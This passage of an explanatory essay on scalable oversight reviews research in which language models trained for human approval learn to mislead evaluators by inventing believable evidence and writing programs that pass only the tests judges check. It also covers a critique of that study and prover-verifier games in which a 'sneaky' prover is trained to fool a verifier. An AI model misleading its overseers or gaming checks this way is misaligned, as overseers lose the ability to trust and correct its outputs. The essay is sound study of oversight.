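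Some advocates also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. This could have helped the weaker ones catch up by giving them points they had missed. It made little difference, so the stronger advocates' advantage probably came mostly from how they developed and presented their points.

It would be a mistake to choose the judge that is hardest to sway, because a judge that decides at random is immune to persuasion but useless as an overseer. The 63% figure is for GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. That model may have been unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, and Suttle and Lillis's further tests suggest that this was true of at least some of the models.

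These cases have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show how often persuasion misled judges. They do show a limit on using rival systems for oversight. In other experiments, the debates that helped judges mostly had evenly matched debaters, and one side was arguing for the correct answer. If the critic argues much less well than the system it criticizes, the judge may side with the system for that reason alone.

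### Approval without correctness

GPT-4 had nothing to gain from the choice of clothing brand. Hila Lifshitz, one of the consultant study's researchers, blames its persistence on a design meant to encourage adoption and keep users engaged. The study didn't test this explanation, but an earlier experiment looked at what happens when developers train a model to win people's approval.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct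 judgments.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
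|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

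The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, which the training had prepared the programs to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the person judging it thought of, but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

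So a system can become harder to oversee without getting better at its task. If a model is rewarded only for approval, the equation for $A$ implies that a small increase in $c$ raises its reward by $a-b$ times that increase, and a small increase in $b$ raises it by $1-c$ times that increase. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the overseer approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model gets ten more answers in a hundred right, approval rises by five percentage points. It rises by the same amount if the model instead gets the overseer to approve 50% of wrong answers.

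The model's incentive to be right is proportional to how much more often the overseer approves right answers than wrong ones, so it weakens as the model gets better at misleading the overseer. If the overseer approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, getting ten more answers in a hundred right raises the model's approval rate by only three percentage points.

### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with the training on questions. The program had cut each passage so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. In the equation, $a-b$ was close to zero because the reward model couldn't check answers. The model being trained had little chance of raising $c$ and could only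 become more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time, training with a reward based on the same kind of human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the other two versions of the training or ask people to judge the results. When they used the newer model but restored the missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the programming task, about a third of the problems also had cut-off text, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these factors explained most of the effect there. They also accept the general danger, and say that training on users' feedback has already caused this problem in commercial systems.

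*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. That is a reasonable defense of using a weak judge, but a poor one for hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, although the researchers say that many companies also cut text short.

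In the original experiment, the model couldn't find the answer and the judge couldn't check it. In the corrected one, both could see the whole passage. Overseers of a very capable system will often be in a third situation, in which the system can find the answer but they can't easily check it.

### Training for legibility

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to this third situation in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a strong model (the prover) to solve grade-school mathematics problems and used a much smaller model (the verifier) to judge its solutions.

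At first, the prover was rewarded only for right answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions got longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The training hadn't rewarded the model for misleading people or for being clear.

They then tried a game with several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains to convince the verifier in two roles, writing correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier learns from these solutions, and a new prover has to find other ways to fool it.

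Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, measured from the average. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

The more convincing a helpful prover's wrong solution is, the larger the prover's penalty. Another version, which gave the same penalty for every solution that didn't fit the prover's role, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning any mathematics.

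Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more were right. People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same model had learned to write both kinds of solution, so a company using this method would have to prevent anyone from requesting the sneaky kind.

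The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The loss might be smaller if one model solved the problem in whatever way worked best and another rewrote the solution for the reader.

The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to judge. With equal computing power, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. The smallest verifier may have been too weak to check the solutions, and the largest may have been so similar to the prover that the prover could predict its mistakes. Better settings might have made the training work in either case, but this is some evidence that an overseer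 can be too close in capability to the system it oversees, as well as too far behind it.

### When being convincing helps

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone. The prover could solve most of the problems, so this resembles a capable system with a weaker judge. With enough training, its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the bad solutions generally delayed the collapse, and with some larger verifiers it had not happened by the end of the experiment. But the researchers found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

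The same skill at persuasion can therefore help or harm oversight, depending on what the training rewards. A simplified version of the helpful prover's reward counts approved right answers and subtracts approved wrong ones:

$$R = ca - (1-c)b.$$

Making wrong answers more convincing now lowers the reward by $1-c$ times the increase in $b$. A reward for approval alone would rise by the same amount. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on $a$ or $b$, so the answers can become unreadable. The training has to reward convincing answers that are right and penalize convincing answers that are wrong.

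To train a model this way, developers need to know which answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key for every problem they trained on. They hope the model will stay legible on questions without one, but they didn't test this. A critic rewarded for exposing mistakes might partly replace the answer key, if it can find the mistakes and convince the judge. A company training a model to give advice on investments or business strategy may have to wait years to learn whether the advice was good, but it can ask users the same day whether they liked it.
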